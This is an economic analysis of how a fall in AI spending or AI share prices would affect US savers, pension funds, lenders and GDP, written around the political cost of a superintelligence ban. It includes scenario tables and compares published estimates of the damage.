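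Apple made up just over 7% of the S&P 500 on 6 November 2026, and Nvidia and Microsoft made up about 6% each, according to finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie unter Druck* (2026). Together with Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, they made up 30.8% on 2 November, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026). That share has barely changed since October 2024, when it was 30.2%. Over the same two years, the ten largest companies grew from 36.4% to 39% of the index, mostly because of gains by Broadcom, Tesla and Eli Lilly. Eli Lilly makes medicines, so the top-ten figure is only a rough guide to AI exposure.

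AI companies account for a larger part of the S&P 500's recent gains than of its value. Bloomberg reported in September, in a story carried by NDTV, that 20 companies, most of them part of the AI trade, had produced nearly three-quarters of the index's 93% gain since ChatGPT's release. Nvidia, whose shares rose by more than 1,300%, produced about 16% of the gain. If the 20 companies' contribution were erased, the index would fall by about 36%, from 193 to 123 on a scale where it stood at 100 when ChatGPT came out.

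A fall of that size would require investors to decide that these companies' growth since 2022 was worth nothing, but much of that growth was real. According to Bloomberg, 19 companies tied to AI produced more than half of the $320 billion growth in S&P 500 profits since the end of 2022. In September, Nvidia's shares cost 16 times its expected profits for the next year, about half the average multiple of the previous four years. That lower valuation is only partly reassuring, because Nvidia's profits come largely from other companies' AI capital spending. As finanzen.ch points out, some of what Microsoft spends on data centers becomes revenue for Nvidia, and a saver with an index fund owns shares in both.

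Index weights can also understate how exposed a saver is to AI news, because AI shares tend to move together. On 23 November, Nvidia rose 31% after reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. At a weight of 5% or 6%, Nvidia accounts for 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points of the index's gain. The rest came from other companies, some of which presumably rose for the same reason.

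### Which companies count as AI firms

The share of the index exposed to AI ranges from 6% to almost half, depending on the definition:

| Companies counted | Share of the S&P 500, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 6% |
| Nvidia and the four hyperscalers | About 23.5% |
| The same five and Apple | 30.8% |
| 41 companies on a list from J.P. Morgan | 48.7% |

Apple's exposure to AI is the hardest to classify among the large companies. Lists of technology giants always include it, but its capital spending fell from $12.7 billion to $9.0 billion in the financial year that ended in September, while Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in a single quarter. Apple's growth comes from the iPhone, and a collapse in AI spending would do little direct damage to that business, although investors selling technology shares might well sell Apple too.

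The highest figure, 49%, comes from the market analyst Jim Bianco. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026), he counts 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, and he acknowledges that no such list is perfect. The utilities sell power to data centers, but also to homes and factories that would keep buying it if AI investment fell. Bianco compares his figure with a Bank of America chart of earlier booms and finds that only nineteenth-century railroads reached a higher concentration. The comparison favors his case because he replaced the chart's current figure with the one for his broader group and left the figures for past booms unchanged.

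None of these definitions measures how much of a company's value depends on AI. Alphabet sells search advertising and Amazon runs the country's largest online shop, and both were enormous before ChatGPT. The five companies in the second row would remain large and profitable if the AI boom ended, with the possible exception of Nvidia, which would be much smaller. For the too-big-to-ban argument, 23.5% is therefore a reasonable figure for the companies at the center of the spending, and 49% is close to an upper limit.

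Savers in specialised funds can have far more exposure than this. The Russell 1000 Growth Index tracks large American companies that investors expect to grow quickly. At the end of October, its ten largest holdings made up 60% of the index, twice the median for the top ten over the past three decades, and Nvidia made up 15%, according to Mint's *Nvidia's 31% Surge Exposes Wall Street's Growing Stock Trap*. Funds whose managers choose the shares are less concentrated, partly because diversification rules limit their largest holdings. The average large-company growth fund had 40% of its money in the same ten companies.

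### Workplace retirement accounts

Many Americans own these shares through a 401(k), a retirement account set up by an employer. Workers, and often their employers, pay into the account, and workers choose from a menu of funds. *Ten stocks account for 39% of S&P 500 capitalization*, a UA.News article citing Fortune, reports that about two-thirds of savers in 401(k) plans run by Fidelity, a large investment company, keep all their plan savings in target-date funds. A target-date fund holds mostly shares while the saver is young and moves into bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. Sean McEvilly, a manager at Vistamark Investments, warned that savers who add a large-company fund to a target-date fund may be buying the same shares twice.

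A 401(k) is a defined-contribution plan, which means the employer promises to contribute money but doesn't guarantee how much the saver will receive. If the shares fall, the saver bears the whole loss.

Suppose that a worker has $100,000 in her account, with $60,000 in an S&P 500 index fund and $40,000 in bonds that keep their value. If AI shares fall by 30%, her loss depends on which companies fall and on whether the rest of the market follows:

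| What happens | Fall in the index fund | Loss on the account |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and the hyperscalers fall 30% | 7.1% | $4,230 |
| All 41 companies on the broad list fall 30% | 14.6% | $8,760 |
| The 41 companies fall 30% and all others fall 10% | 19.7% | $11,840 |

Even the last of these leaves her with more than $88,000. The loss would be unpleasant, but it would probably follow years of gains. Stocks rose slightly more than 50% over the five years before the Fortune article, so $100 invested at the start would still be worth about $128 after a 14.6% fall. The political difficulty is that people may compare their balance with last month's rather than with the one from five years ago.

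A saver's age affects both the size of the loss and the time left to recover from it. In the middle case, a 30-year-old with $30,000, 90% of it in the index fund, would lose about $3,900 and have decades to recover. A 60-year-old with $500,000, half of it in the fund, would lose about $36,500. The older saver would lose a smaller percentage because of the safer mix, but nine times as much money, shortly before needing it. In June 2026, a record 769,000 Fidelity savers had 401(k) balances above $1 million, and their average age was 58.

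So far, savers have shown little sign of panic. In the third quarter of 2026, 96% of Fidelity's 401(k) participants kept their contributions steady or raised them, even though the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 had fallen 11% between early June and the end of July. But that quarter ended before November's much sharper falls, and savers had no law to blame for their losses.

### Pensions with a guaranteed benefit

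Teachers, police officers and other state and local employees usually have a defined-benefit pension, which pays a sum set by a formula. A typical formula pays 2% of final salary for each year worked, so a teacher who retires after 30 years on a salary of $80,000 gets $48,000 a year, even if AI shares fall. The pension fund still relies on returns from its shares, including those of AI companies. If they do badly, the state or city has to make up the shortfall with money from taxpayers, from other public services or from higher contributions by current workers.

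A public pension fund with $100 billion, 30% of it in an S&P 500 index fund, would lose about $4.4 billion if shares in the 41 companies on the broad list fell by 30%. Governments usually fill such gaps over many years. Over 20 years, this one would cost about $220 million a year before interest.

A fall in AI shares could therefore have very different political consequences depending on who bears the loss. A 401(k) saver sees it on her next statement and can connect it with a vote in Congress that month. Taxpayers who cover a state pension fund's losses may not notice until years later, when the state's pension contributions rise slightly, and by then the members of Congress who voted for the ban may have retired. Private companies that still offer guaranteed pensions must also make up shortfalls, at their shareholders' expense. If such a company goes bankrupt, a federal insurer, the Pension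 Benefit Guaranty Corporation, pays its pensioners up to a legal limit.

Public pension funds also hold private investments, including loans for data centers, so the share index does not capture all of their exposure.

### Foreign holders

Foreign investors would bear part of the losses from any fall in American share prices. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, and Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund, which manages reserves for public pensions, both own shares in large American technology companies. Both funds invest across the world's stock markets largely in proportion to company value, so American technology shares became a bigger part of their holdings as the prices of those shares rose.

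Foreign shareholders' losses matter less to an American politician because those shareholders cannot vote in the United States. If a headline said that a ban had wiped $5 trillion off the stock market, that figure would include their losses and overstate the loss to American voters. Imported servers have a similar effect on the growth figures, making the gross number larger than the American one.

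Under an international ban, these losses would matter politically again, because each government would have to answer to its own savers. South Korea would be especially exposed. Its National Pension Service owns American technology shares and large stakes in the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, so a fall in AI spending would reduce the country's exports and its pension reserves at the same time.

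### Many small owners and a few large ones

The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, conducted every three years, shows that more than half of American families own shares, mostly through retirement accounts and other funds. The Fed's Distributional Financial Accounts show that the richest tenth of households own the great majority of shares by value and that the poorer half own almost none.

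Share ownership is both widespread and concentrated, and these two facts have different political effects. If AI shares fell by 30% and the index fund fell by 14.6%, a household with $15,000 in the fund would lose about $2,200, and a household with $3 million would lose about $438,000. Because ownership is widespread, tens of millions of voters would notice a fall, though most would have a modest loss. Because it is also concentrated, a much smaller group has a strong reason to oppose a ban and the money for lobbyists and campaign donations. Households with no shares would lose nothing directly, though some people in them might lose work if the economy slowed.

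AI developers' own shareholders are the most exposed. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together hold about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the company's November IPO price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A 30% fall in the share price would cost them about $45 billion. However, large shareholders do not always oppose slowing AI. Amodei called for slower development two months before the listing, when most of that fortune was already at stake, though he did not call for a ban.

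### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI on the stock market

Until June 2026, ordinary savers could invest in the leading specialist AI developers only indirectly, mainly through large companies that had bought stakes in them. A superintelligence ban would affect those developers most directly, so their stock market listings change who is exposed to a ban.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June, raising $75 billion at first and about $86 billion in total. Anthropic followed on 19 November with a record $81.3 billion (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*). SpaceX was by then worth about $1.95 trillion. Anthropic ended its first day at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.75–1.8 trillion counting shares due to employees. It set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq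 in record-breaking IPO*), which would be about $16 billion. OpenAI is still private, but its president, Greg Brockman, believes it could be ready to list in 2027.

Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had joined the S&P 500 when Anthropic listed, so a saver with only an S&P 500 fund did not yet own either directly. The saver did own a little of Anthropic through other companies. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon were among the buyers of a further $26 billion of Anthropic stock in a private sale alongside the listing, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). That sum is small next to the value of the buyers, since Microsoft and Nvidia alone were worth $7.4 trillion.

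If Anthropic joined the S&P 500, index funds would at first have less exposure to it than its total value suggests, because the index weights companies by their tradable shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares, roughly 7% of the company, worth about $95 billion at the first day's close. Apple's value of $5.1 trillion is a little over 7% of the S&P 500, which implies that the whole index is worth around $70 trillion. Anthropic would therefore enter at about 0.14%, or $140 of every $100,000 in an index fund. If all its existing shares became tradable, its weight would rise to about 1.8%, or $1,800.

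Most of the change in ownership would come as lock-ups expire. A lock-up bars employees and early investors from selling their shares for a set period after a listing. When it ends, more shares become tradable, the company's weight in the index rises, and index funds have to buy more shares whatever the price. Ownership then moves from founders, employees and venture capitalists to people saving for retirement. In one scenario from the investment firm Russell Investments, reported by Mint, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX together make up 6–8% of the Russell 1000 Growth Index by early 2028. The 255 smallest companies in that index currently make up about 6%.

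### What AI companies owe

Lenders are exposed to AI as well as shareholders, because AI companies increasingly borrow to build data centers. The hyperscalers used to pay for these out of the profits from their other businesses, but their spending has grown so large that those profits no longer cover it comfortably. When a company's value falls, its shareholders lose first, but if it cannot repay its debts, its lenders lose money too.

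The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026 examined this borrowing. Companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). Such borrowing made up nearly a third of all bonds from financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6% three years earlier. The Fed put the publicly traded debt still outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

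The Bank of England gives a much lower share. It expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all borrowing by financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England counts only hyperscalers, while the Fed includes other borrowers and leaves financial companies out of the total. Adding chipmakers and data-center operators to the Bank of England's count would put the sector's borrowing above that of most governments, including Britain's.

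The companies have also made promises that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. Suppose a developer sets up a separate company to own one data center. That company borrows $8 billion, and a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease with enough rent to repay the loan. The hyperscaler has not borrowed anything, and the lease does not appear among its liabilities until it begins, but the lender is relying on the hyperscaler's rent.

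By the second quarter of 2026, seven large technology companies had more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). Their ordinary debt was smaller. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expected it to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, in a speech quoted in Richter's *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (2026). The Bank of England gives a similar total for the hyperscalers, more than $4 trillion in debt and other commitments.

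The $3 trillion of commitments is a maximum, and nobody expects the companies to lose that much. It includes contracts for electricity that they could use or perhaps resell, and guarantees that may never cost them anything. It also counts payments due many years from now at face value. At an interest rate of 5%, a company that owes $100 in 15 years can cover it by setting aside $48 today. Companies discount their ordinary debt when they report it, so adding the commitments to that debt, as many headlines do, overstates the commitments.

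Chip guarantees are more worrying than their size suggests. A small cloud company may borrow money to buy chips and use the chips as collateral. Chips lose value quickly as they age, so the manufacturer sometimes promises the lender a minimum resale price. If the guaranteed price is $300 million and the chips sell for only $100 million, the manufacturer pays the other $200 million. These guarantees cost the manufacturer most when demand for chips collapses, which is also when its own sales would be falling.

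Hyperscalers and chipmakers have also invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which use the money to rent or buy computing power from the same investors. These stakes are small for the investors but "critical for the smaller firms", as Barr put it in Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'*. An investor that stops funding a start-up also loses a customer.

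### Banks, insurers and private lenders

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in building AI, including large technology firms, data-center developers, private-credit vehicles and electricity utilities (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026). Exposure means the amount at stake, and the likely loss is far smaller. A utility involved in a data-center project still sells power to a city, and Microsoft could lose much of its market value without missing a loan payment. The weaker borrowers are developers and start-ups that depend on new funding, and their costs had risen sharply in the months before Barr's speech. On the day the Fed's report came out, the OCC, another American bank regulator, warned that lenders to the buildout face risks from opaque funding, rapidly aging hardware and local opposition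 to data centers (Hill, *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026).

Private credit lenders are harder to trace. These are investment funds that lend directly to companies, without a bank or a public bond sale. They get much of their money from insurers and pension funds, which favor long-term loans because they owe pensions far into the future. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) warns that disappointing AI revenues would hit these institutions and private lenders, whose exposure it puts at several times that of the banks. It gives no detailed breakdown of their holdings, so the claim is a reason for concern more than a measurement. The Fed found that the largest life insurers were borrowing heavily by historical standards, which leaves them less able than usual to absorb losses. A retired couple living on an annuity could depend on data-center loans through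 their insurer without owning any shares, although the insurer's capital would absorb losses before their payments were at risk.

Of the 23 financial professionals who answered the survey behind the Fed's report, 20 (87%) named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, though some were thinking of cyberattacks. Barr was "less concerned about direct losses", because debt still funds a limited part of the boom and the big banks have plenty of capital. He worried more about hedge funds that borrow to buy shares, since a sharp fall in prices can force them to sell quickly and push prices down further.

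A fall in share prices in November partly tested how far such losses spread to other markets. In the week before Nvidia's rebound, companies on the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Some hedge funds cut their borrowing and made the fall worse. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, found that the damage to other markets had been limited. Prices recovered part of the loss within days, which might not have happened after a lasting legal change. The Bank warned that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares could have to sell other assets as well, including government bonds. Borrowing costs could then rise for households and governments that had never invested in AI.

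## What would be lost if AI spending or share prices fell

The American economy depends on AI investment to the extent that its output would be lower after a fall in AI spending than if the boom had continued. AI's share of recent growth doesn't measure this difference, because it is an accounting result that leaves out what would have happened otherwise. A country could draw a third of its growth from AI and depend on it very little if the workers and money involved could quickly move to other uses. It could also depend on AI more than the growth figures suggest if falling share prices made households spend less on restaurants and cars.

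The gap has three parts:

Loss of GDP = (AI spending lost − imports that stop with it) + household spending lost − activity that takes its place

### Flat spending and a full stop

Economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI investment of about $600 billion in 2026, some 2% of GDP, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). Suppose that 60% of any change in that spending falls on imports, as in the earlier example of a single data center. In an economy of $31 trillion, the direct effects over the following year would be as follows, in billions of dollars:

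| AI spending next year | Change in spending | Change in imports | Change in GDP | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 25% to 750 | +150 | +90 | +60 | +0.19 points |
| Stays at 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls 10% to 540 | −60 | −36 | −24 | −0.08 points |
| Halves to 300 | −300 | −180 | −120 | −0.39 points |
| Stops | −600 | −360 | −240 | −0.77 points |

If AI spending stays flat, growth is 0.19 percentage points lower than it would have been with the 25% rise, but output doesn't shrink. If spending stops entirely, the economy also loses the whole American part of the existing spending, so growth is almost a full percentage point lower than with the rise. Growth is reduced for one year, but output stays $240 billion lower until something else replaces the data centers.

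If a third of the money went abroad instead of 60%, a full stop would cost $400 billion, or 1.3% of GDP.

Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics calculated in November 2026 that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take around 0.1% off GDP growth, CBS News reports, which is close to the result in the table. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sounds more worried in Asianet Newsable's *AI Boom Is Triggering 'Dutch Disease' In The US Economy*. He calculates that AI investment is rising by about 0.85% of GDP a year, compared with 0.5% at the peak of the housing boom and 0.15% in the telecom boom, and warns that it could fall just as fast. He doesn't appear to subtract imports. With 60% of the spending going abroad, a fall at that pace would directly reduce growth by about a third of a percentage point a year.

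Using his own models, a Reuters columnist estimates in Gulf Times' *What if the AI boom goes into reverse?* that a 5% fall in US technology investment could reduce GDP by up to one percentage point within a year, a much larger effect. Annual investment in technology equipment and software is about $1.5 trillion, so a 5% fall is $75 billion, while a point of GDP is about $310 billion. Each lost dollar of investment would have to reduce output by about four dollars, even before subtracting imports. A simultaneous collapse in share prices and confidence could account for some of that loss, but the column doesn't show the calculation. The column's own historical example also counts against such a large effect, because technology investment fell by 18.6% over the two years after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000 and the recession that followed was shallow.

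### What else the money and workers could do

Some of the lost output would come back, because builders and lenders who had worked for AI companies could serve other customers. The more AI investment is displacing other investment now, an effect called crowding out, the more output would come back. For example, canceling a data center would let a factory go ahead if the data center's electricians would otherwise have wired the factory, but it would only put them out of work if they would otherwise have been unemployed.

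Paul Krugman, in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that AI spending is already displacing other investment on a very large scale. He finds that since the start of 2023, business investment in technology has risen as a share of GDP while all other investment has fallen. He mainly blames high interest rates, which AI companies' demand for money has pushed up. Data centers also compete with other businesses for electricity and chips, and he notes that soaring chip prices are hurting makers of cars and personal computers. During the 1990s technology boom, other investment rose too. He attributes the difference to foreign money, which paid for much of that boom but is not doing so this time.

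In the last quarter of 2025, investment in computer and communications equipment rose by 61% while investment in other equipment fell by 17%, according to the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, cited in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026). The National Memo reports that construction of business structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, and that companies in several parts of the country can't find construction workers.

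Goldman's economists, Jessica Rindels and David Mericle, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in August. They found that AI borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, perhaps reducing their investment by $10 billion, less than 2% of AI investment. They did find that data centers displaced other construction projects, and gross margins on data centers are more than twice those on projects outside technology. Companies that pay for AI also cut back on other software, but this mostly shifts spending and has little effect on GDP.

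The two sides were partly describing different months. Mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point over the past year, mostly in September and October, after Goldman's note. Krugman's comparison shows a correlation but doesn't prove causation. In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, the institute's chief economist, Josh Bivens, raises other possible causes of weak investment, including uncertainty about tariffs and large-scale deportations. Deportations also remove construction workers directly. Business Standard's *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields* names the federal deficit and the war with Iran as further reasons for high interest rates, although the surge in AI borrowing is hard to dismiss as a factor.

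By the autumn of 2026, AI spending was probably displacing well over $10 billion of other investment, though nothing in the evidence suggests it was doing so dollar for dollar.

The displaced activity would also take time to return. Bond yields can fall within hours when investors expect less borrowing, but a housebuilder who benefits from cheaper loans still needs land, permits and buyers. An electrician can change employers in weeks if there is work nearby. Memory manufacturers could probably shift some production back to ordinary computers and cars within months, though AI processors that have already been made can't be used in cars. Electricity would take the longest to free up, because existing data centers would keep using it and canceling new ones would save only the power they would have needed later.

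By Krugman's own account, crowding out occurs only when the economy is near full employment. In a slump, many workers and much equipment are already idle, so releasing more of them doesn't lead businesses to build factories. The economy would therefore have a better chance of replacing lost AI spending if the decline were gradual than if it were a sudden crash.

The Federal Reserve could help by cutting interest rates. In *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) advises central banks to cut quickly if the AI boom ends badly. The Fed raised rates in September, and by October markets expected another rise in December, according to Fakti's *AI boom pushes up interest rates*. Higher rates give the Fed more room to cut, but inflation might make it hesitate. Slok observes that high rates hold back housing and car sales while doing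 little to slow AI, which suggests that cuts would help those sales even if they did little for AI. Congress is less able to help because government debt is at record levels. Bivens also thinks that recent cuts to food aid and Medicaid have weakened the programs that automatically support spending in a recession.

### How share prices affect household spending

The wealth effect is the change in household spending caused by a change in the value of what households own. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), a post for the French central bank, explains that people whose shares have risen feel richer in the long run, find it easier to borrow, and see less need to save for emergencies. When shares fall, these effects reverse.

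Bivens offers a simple calculation of the damage. It starts from the price-earnings ratio, the price investors pay for each dollar of a company's annual profit. He puts the ratio for the American stock market at 40 and supposes that it returns to 30, slightly above its average from 1989 to 2019. If profits stay the same, share prices have to fall by a quarter:

- Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they lose $10 trillion.
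- They spend about 2 cents less for each dollar lost, which comes to $200 billion.
- That is about 0.65% of GDP.

Bivens doubts that such a loss would push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. In his slides for the same briefing, *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, he says that the fall could take more than a year and that AI accounts for only part of the market's recent growth. To this loss he adds 0.35% for AI capital spending, for a total of about 1% of GDP. He calls that "halfway to recession" because he puts the economy's sustainable growth at a little under 2%. Adding the two makes sense because investors who stop believing in AI profits will also stop paying for data centers. In a later summary for the Economic Policy Institute, he says the combined contribution has risen above one percentage point.

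After a crash, headlines would quote the $10 trillion loss in share value, which is fifty times the fall in spending. That loss reflects lower expected profits and doesn't necessarily mean that the country would produce less. Bivens points out that AI could make the economy much more productive without making its developers profitable, perhaps because competition drives prices down. Shareholders would then be poorer, but nearly everyone else would be better off.

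Economists disagree about how much spending changes with each dollar of wealth. One estimate is 2 cents, but Ma (2025), writing in Fortune, gives a figure of 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. At 5 cents, the $10 trillion loss that Bivens considers would reduce spending by $500 billion, or 1.6% of GDP.

### Estimates of the damage

Stephen Brown, another economist at Capital Economics, told CBS News that rising share prices were adding about 0.5% to growth in 2026. He expected a 20% fall in the S&P 500 to turn that boost into a 0.5% drag. He said the resulting swing of 1% of GDP would mean a sharp slowdown but not a recession.

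Brown's estimate agrees closely with Bivens's, although it looks harsher and assumes a smaller fall in share prices. By Bivens's method, a 20% fall would cost households $8 trillion and reduce their spending by $160 billion, or 0.5% of GDP, the same as Brown's drag. Brown reaches 1% because he also counts the boost to growth that would disappear. His estimate is the better guide to how much growth would slow, and Bivens's is the better guide to how far spending would drop below its present level.

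The evidence on how much share prices have already raised spending is less consistent. Bigot and Espic attribute about half of the 2.1% growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. Their statistical model relates quarterly consumption to income, government transfers, credit, unemployment and the S&P 500. Its long-run part treats the richest fifth of households separately because they spend less of each extra dollar. Consumption is about 70% of GDP, so their result implies that rising wealth added roughly 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth. In August, Menzie Chinn used this result on Econbrowser to estimate that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth merely stopped growing in 2026. He found that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to cause this.

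INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, estimates that the wealth effect added only 0.1 points to American growth in 2025. Part of the gap between this and Bigot and Espic's estimate may arise because INSEE is discussing wealth created by the rise of AI. An Economist article in the Bunbury Herald attributes nearly half of the past year's increase in Americans' wealth to AI-related assets, but half of Bigot and Espic's effect would still be about 0.35 points, more than three times INSEE's figure. Oxford Economics' *US Consumers still riding the "wealth effect" coattails* (2025) falls between the two estimates, crediting wealth gains with almost a third of the rise in consumer spending since the pandemic began.

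Bigot and Espic probably overstate the effect somewhat. They fitted their model to data from 1990 to 2019, so applying it to 2025 assumes that households still behave as they did then. Share prices also rise on good economic news, which can persuade even people who own no shares to spend more. But wages can't explain the recent strength of consumption. Total wages rose by only 0.6% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The National Memo, so households must have paid for much of their extra spending by saving less or drawing on wealth.

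The most alarming estimate comes from Gita Gopinath, a former top IMF official, who calculated in The Economist in 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion. Consumption growth would fall by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by two, before counting any fall in investment. By May 2026 she had raised the GDP figure to about 2.5 points, enough for "a recession just purely coming from a wealth shock", as she put it in Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026).

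Her assumed loss is twice Bivens's. She also appears to assume that households would cut spending more for each dollar lost, since two points of GDP was about $600 billion in 2025, or 3 cents per dollar lost.

| Estimate | What falls | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics, in CBS News | AI spending, by 10% in a year | About 0.1% off growth |
| Gulf Times | Technology investment, by 5% | Up to 1 point of GDP |
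| Econbrowser | Nothing, but household wealth stops growing | About two-thirds of a point off growth |
| Economic Policy Institute | Share prices, by 25% | 0.65% of GDP |
| Capital Economics, in CBS News | S&P 500, by 20% | Swing of about 1% of GDP |
| IMF, October 2026 | AI investment and asset prices | Output 1.8% lower by 2028 |
| Gopinath, 2025 | Household wealth, by over $20 trillion | 2 points off growth |
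| Gopinath, May 2026, in Axios | Share prices, on the dot-com scale | About 2.5 points of GDP |

*IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) describes a scenario in which disappointment over AI's productivity or profits causes a sharp fall in investment and asset prices, with a cumulative output loss of 1.8% over roughly two years. If the loss were spread evenly, it would reduce growth by about 0.9 percentage points a year. The IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*, so growth would fall to about 1.4%.

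Other countries would also lose. The IMF's scenario lowers world output by 1.1%, which the IMF considers unlikely to amount to a global recession. Gopinath estimates that a dot-com-sized crash would cost foreign investors more than $15 trillion, about a fifth of the rest of the world's annual output. After such losses, foreigners would buy fewer American exports, and most of the simpler calculations leave out this effect.

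### Why 2008 was worse than 2001

American share prices fell by similar percentages in the dot-com bust and the 2008 financial crisis, but the damage was very different.

| | Dot-com bust | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Down 50%, March 2000 to October 2002 | Down 57%, October 2007 to March 2009 |
| What else fell | Technology investment, by 18.6% over two years | House prices, by more than a quarter |
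| Main source of money | Sales of shares | Mortgages and other debt |
| Highest unemployment rate | 6.3% in 2003 | 10% in 2009 |

The fall in the S&P 500 after 2000 (Quartz, *The AI boom echoes the '90s dot-com bubble, IMF says*, 2025) led to a shallow recession in 2001. The recession that began at the end of 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s, and several large banks failed.

The difference came mainly from debt. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares in an internet start-up that goes bankrupt. She loses $100, and the loss doesn't spread to anyone else. Now suppose a family buys a $300,000 house with a $15,000 deposit and a $285,000 mortgage. House prices fall by 20%, the family stops paying, and the bank sells the house for $240,000. The bank has lost $45,000, nearly 16% of the loan. If a third of its borrowers default in the same way, it loses more than 5% of everything it lent, which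 is enough to wipe out a bank with $5 of capital for every $100 of loans. The bank's own lenders then take losses, and everyone who needs cash sells houses or securities at the same time, which pushes prices down again.

Bivens estimates that people cut their spending by two or three times as much for a dollar of lost housing wealth as for a dollar lost in shares. Relative to the size of the economy, the $10 trillion loss he considers is about half of what households lost between 2006 and 2009, and half of that earlier loss was in housing. He blames the slow recovery in the 2010s on governments that cut their own spending too soon, so the damage from a bust also depends on how politicians respond.

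In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, put AI on the dot-com side of this comparison. The boom "is not financed by debt", he said in an interview in Newsmax's *IMF: AI Investment Boom May Lead to Bust, But Not Systemic Crisis* (2025), so shareholders would bear the losses. This is less true now, because the hyperscalers have since borrowed heavily, and a year later the IMF described the industry as highly leveraged, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026). Bivens's reassurance that companies were paying for data centers mostly out of profits also rests on older data. Even so, most of the debt belongs to companies with large profits from other businesses, which makes them much safer borrowers than a family that put down 5% on a house.

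A given percentage fall in share prices would destroy more wealth, relative to GDP, than it would have in the dot-com era. In January 2026, the IMF put the value of the American stock market at 226% of GDP, up from 132% in 2001, though it estimated that shares were only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com era. A 25% fall now would destroy wealth worth 57% of GDP, nearly as much as the 66% that a 50% fall would have destroyed at the 2001 level. A crash now could therefore lead to a worse recession than the mild one of 2001.

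### A mild fall and a severe one

The figures above allow a rough estimate of the losses from two possible falls. The baseline for both is a $31 trillion economy that grows by 2.3%, while AI spending rises 25% to $750 billion and share prices stay level. All the losses are assumed to occur within one year.

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending after the fall | $540 billion | $300 billion |
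| Shortfall from $750 billion | $210 billion | $450 billion |
| Share of the shortfall that falls on imports | 60% | 60% |
| Direct loss of output | $84 billion | $180 billion |
| Fall in share prices | 20% | 50% |
| Loss on households' $40 trillion of shares | $8 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Spending cut per dollar lost | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| Loss of household spending | $160 billion | $600 billion |
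| Losses recovered through rate cuts and other investment | 25% | None |
| Net loss | $183 billion, or 0.6% of GDP | $780 billion, or 2.5% of GDP |
| Economic growth | 1.7% | −0.2% |

In the mild case, growth would be close to the rate Bivens considers sustainable, so unemployment would rise little if at all. The 25% recovery is the least certain assumption. Without it, the loss would be 0.8% of GDP and growth would be 1.5%, still well short of a recession.

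The severe case produces a recession, though a shallower one than in 2008. It assumes no recovery within the year because employers rarely expand during a crash. It also assumes that households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a figure that is disputed. At 2 cents, the economy would still grow by about 0.4%, and at Ma's figure of 5 cents, it would shrink by 1.5%.

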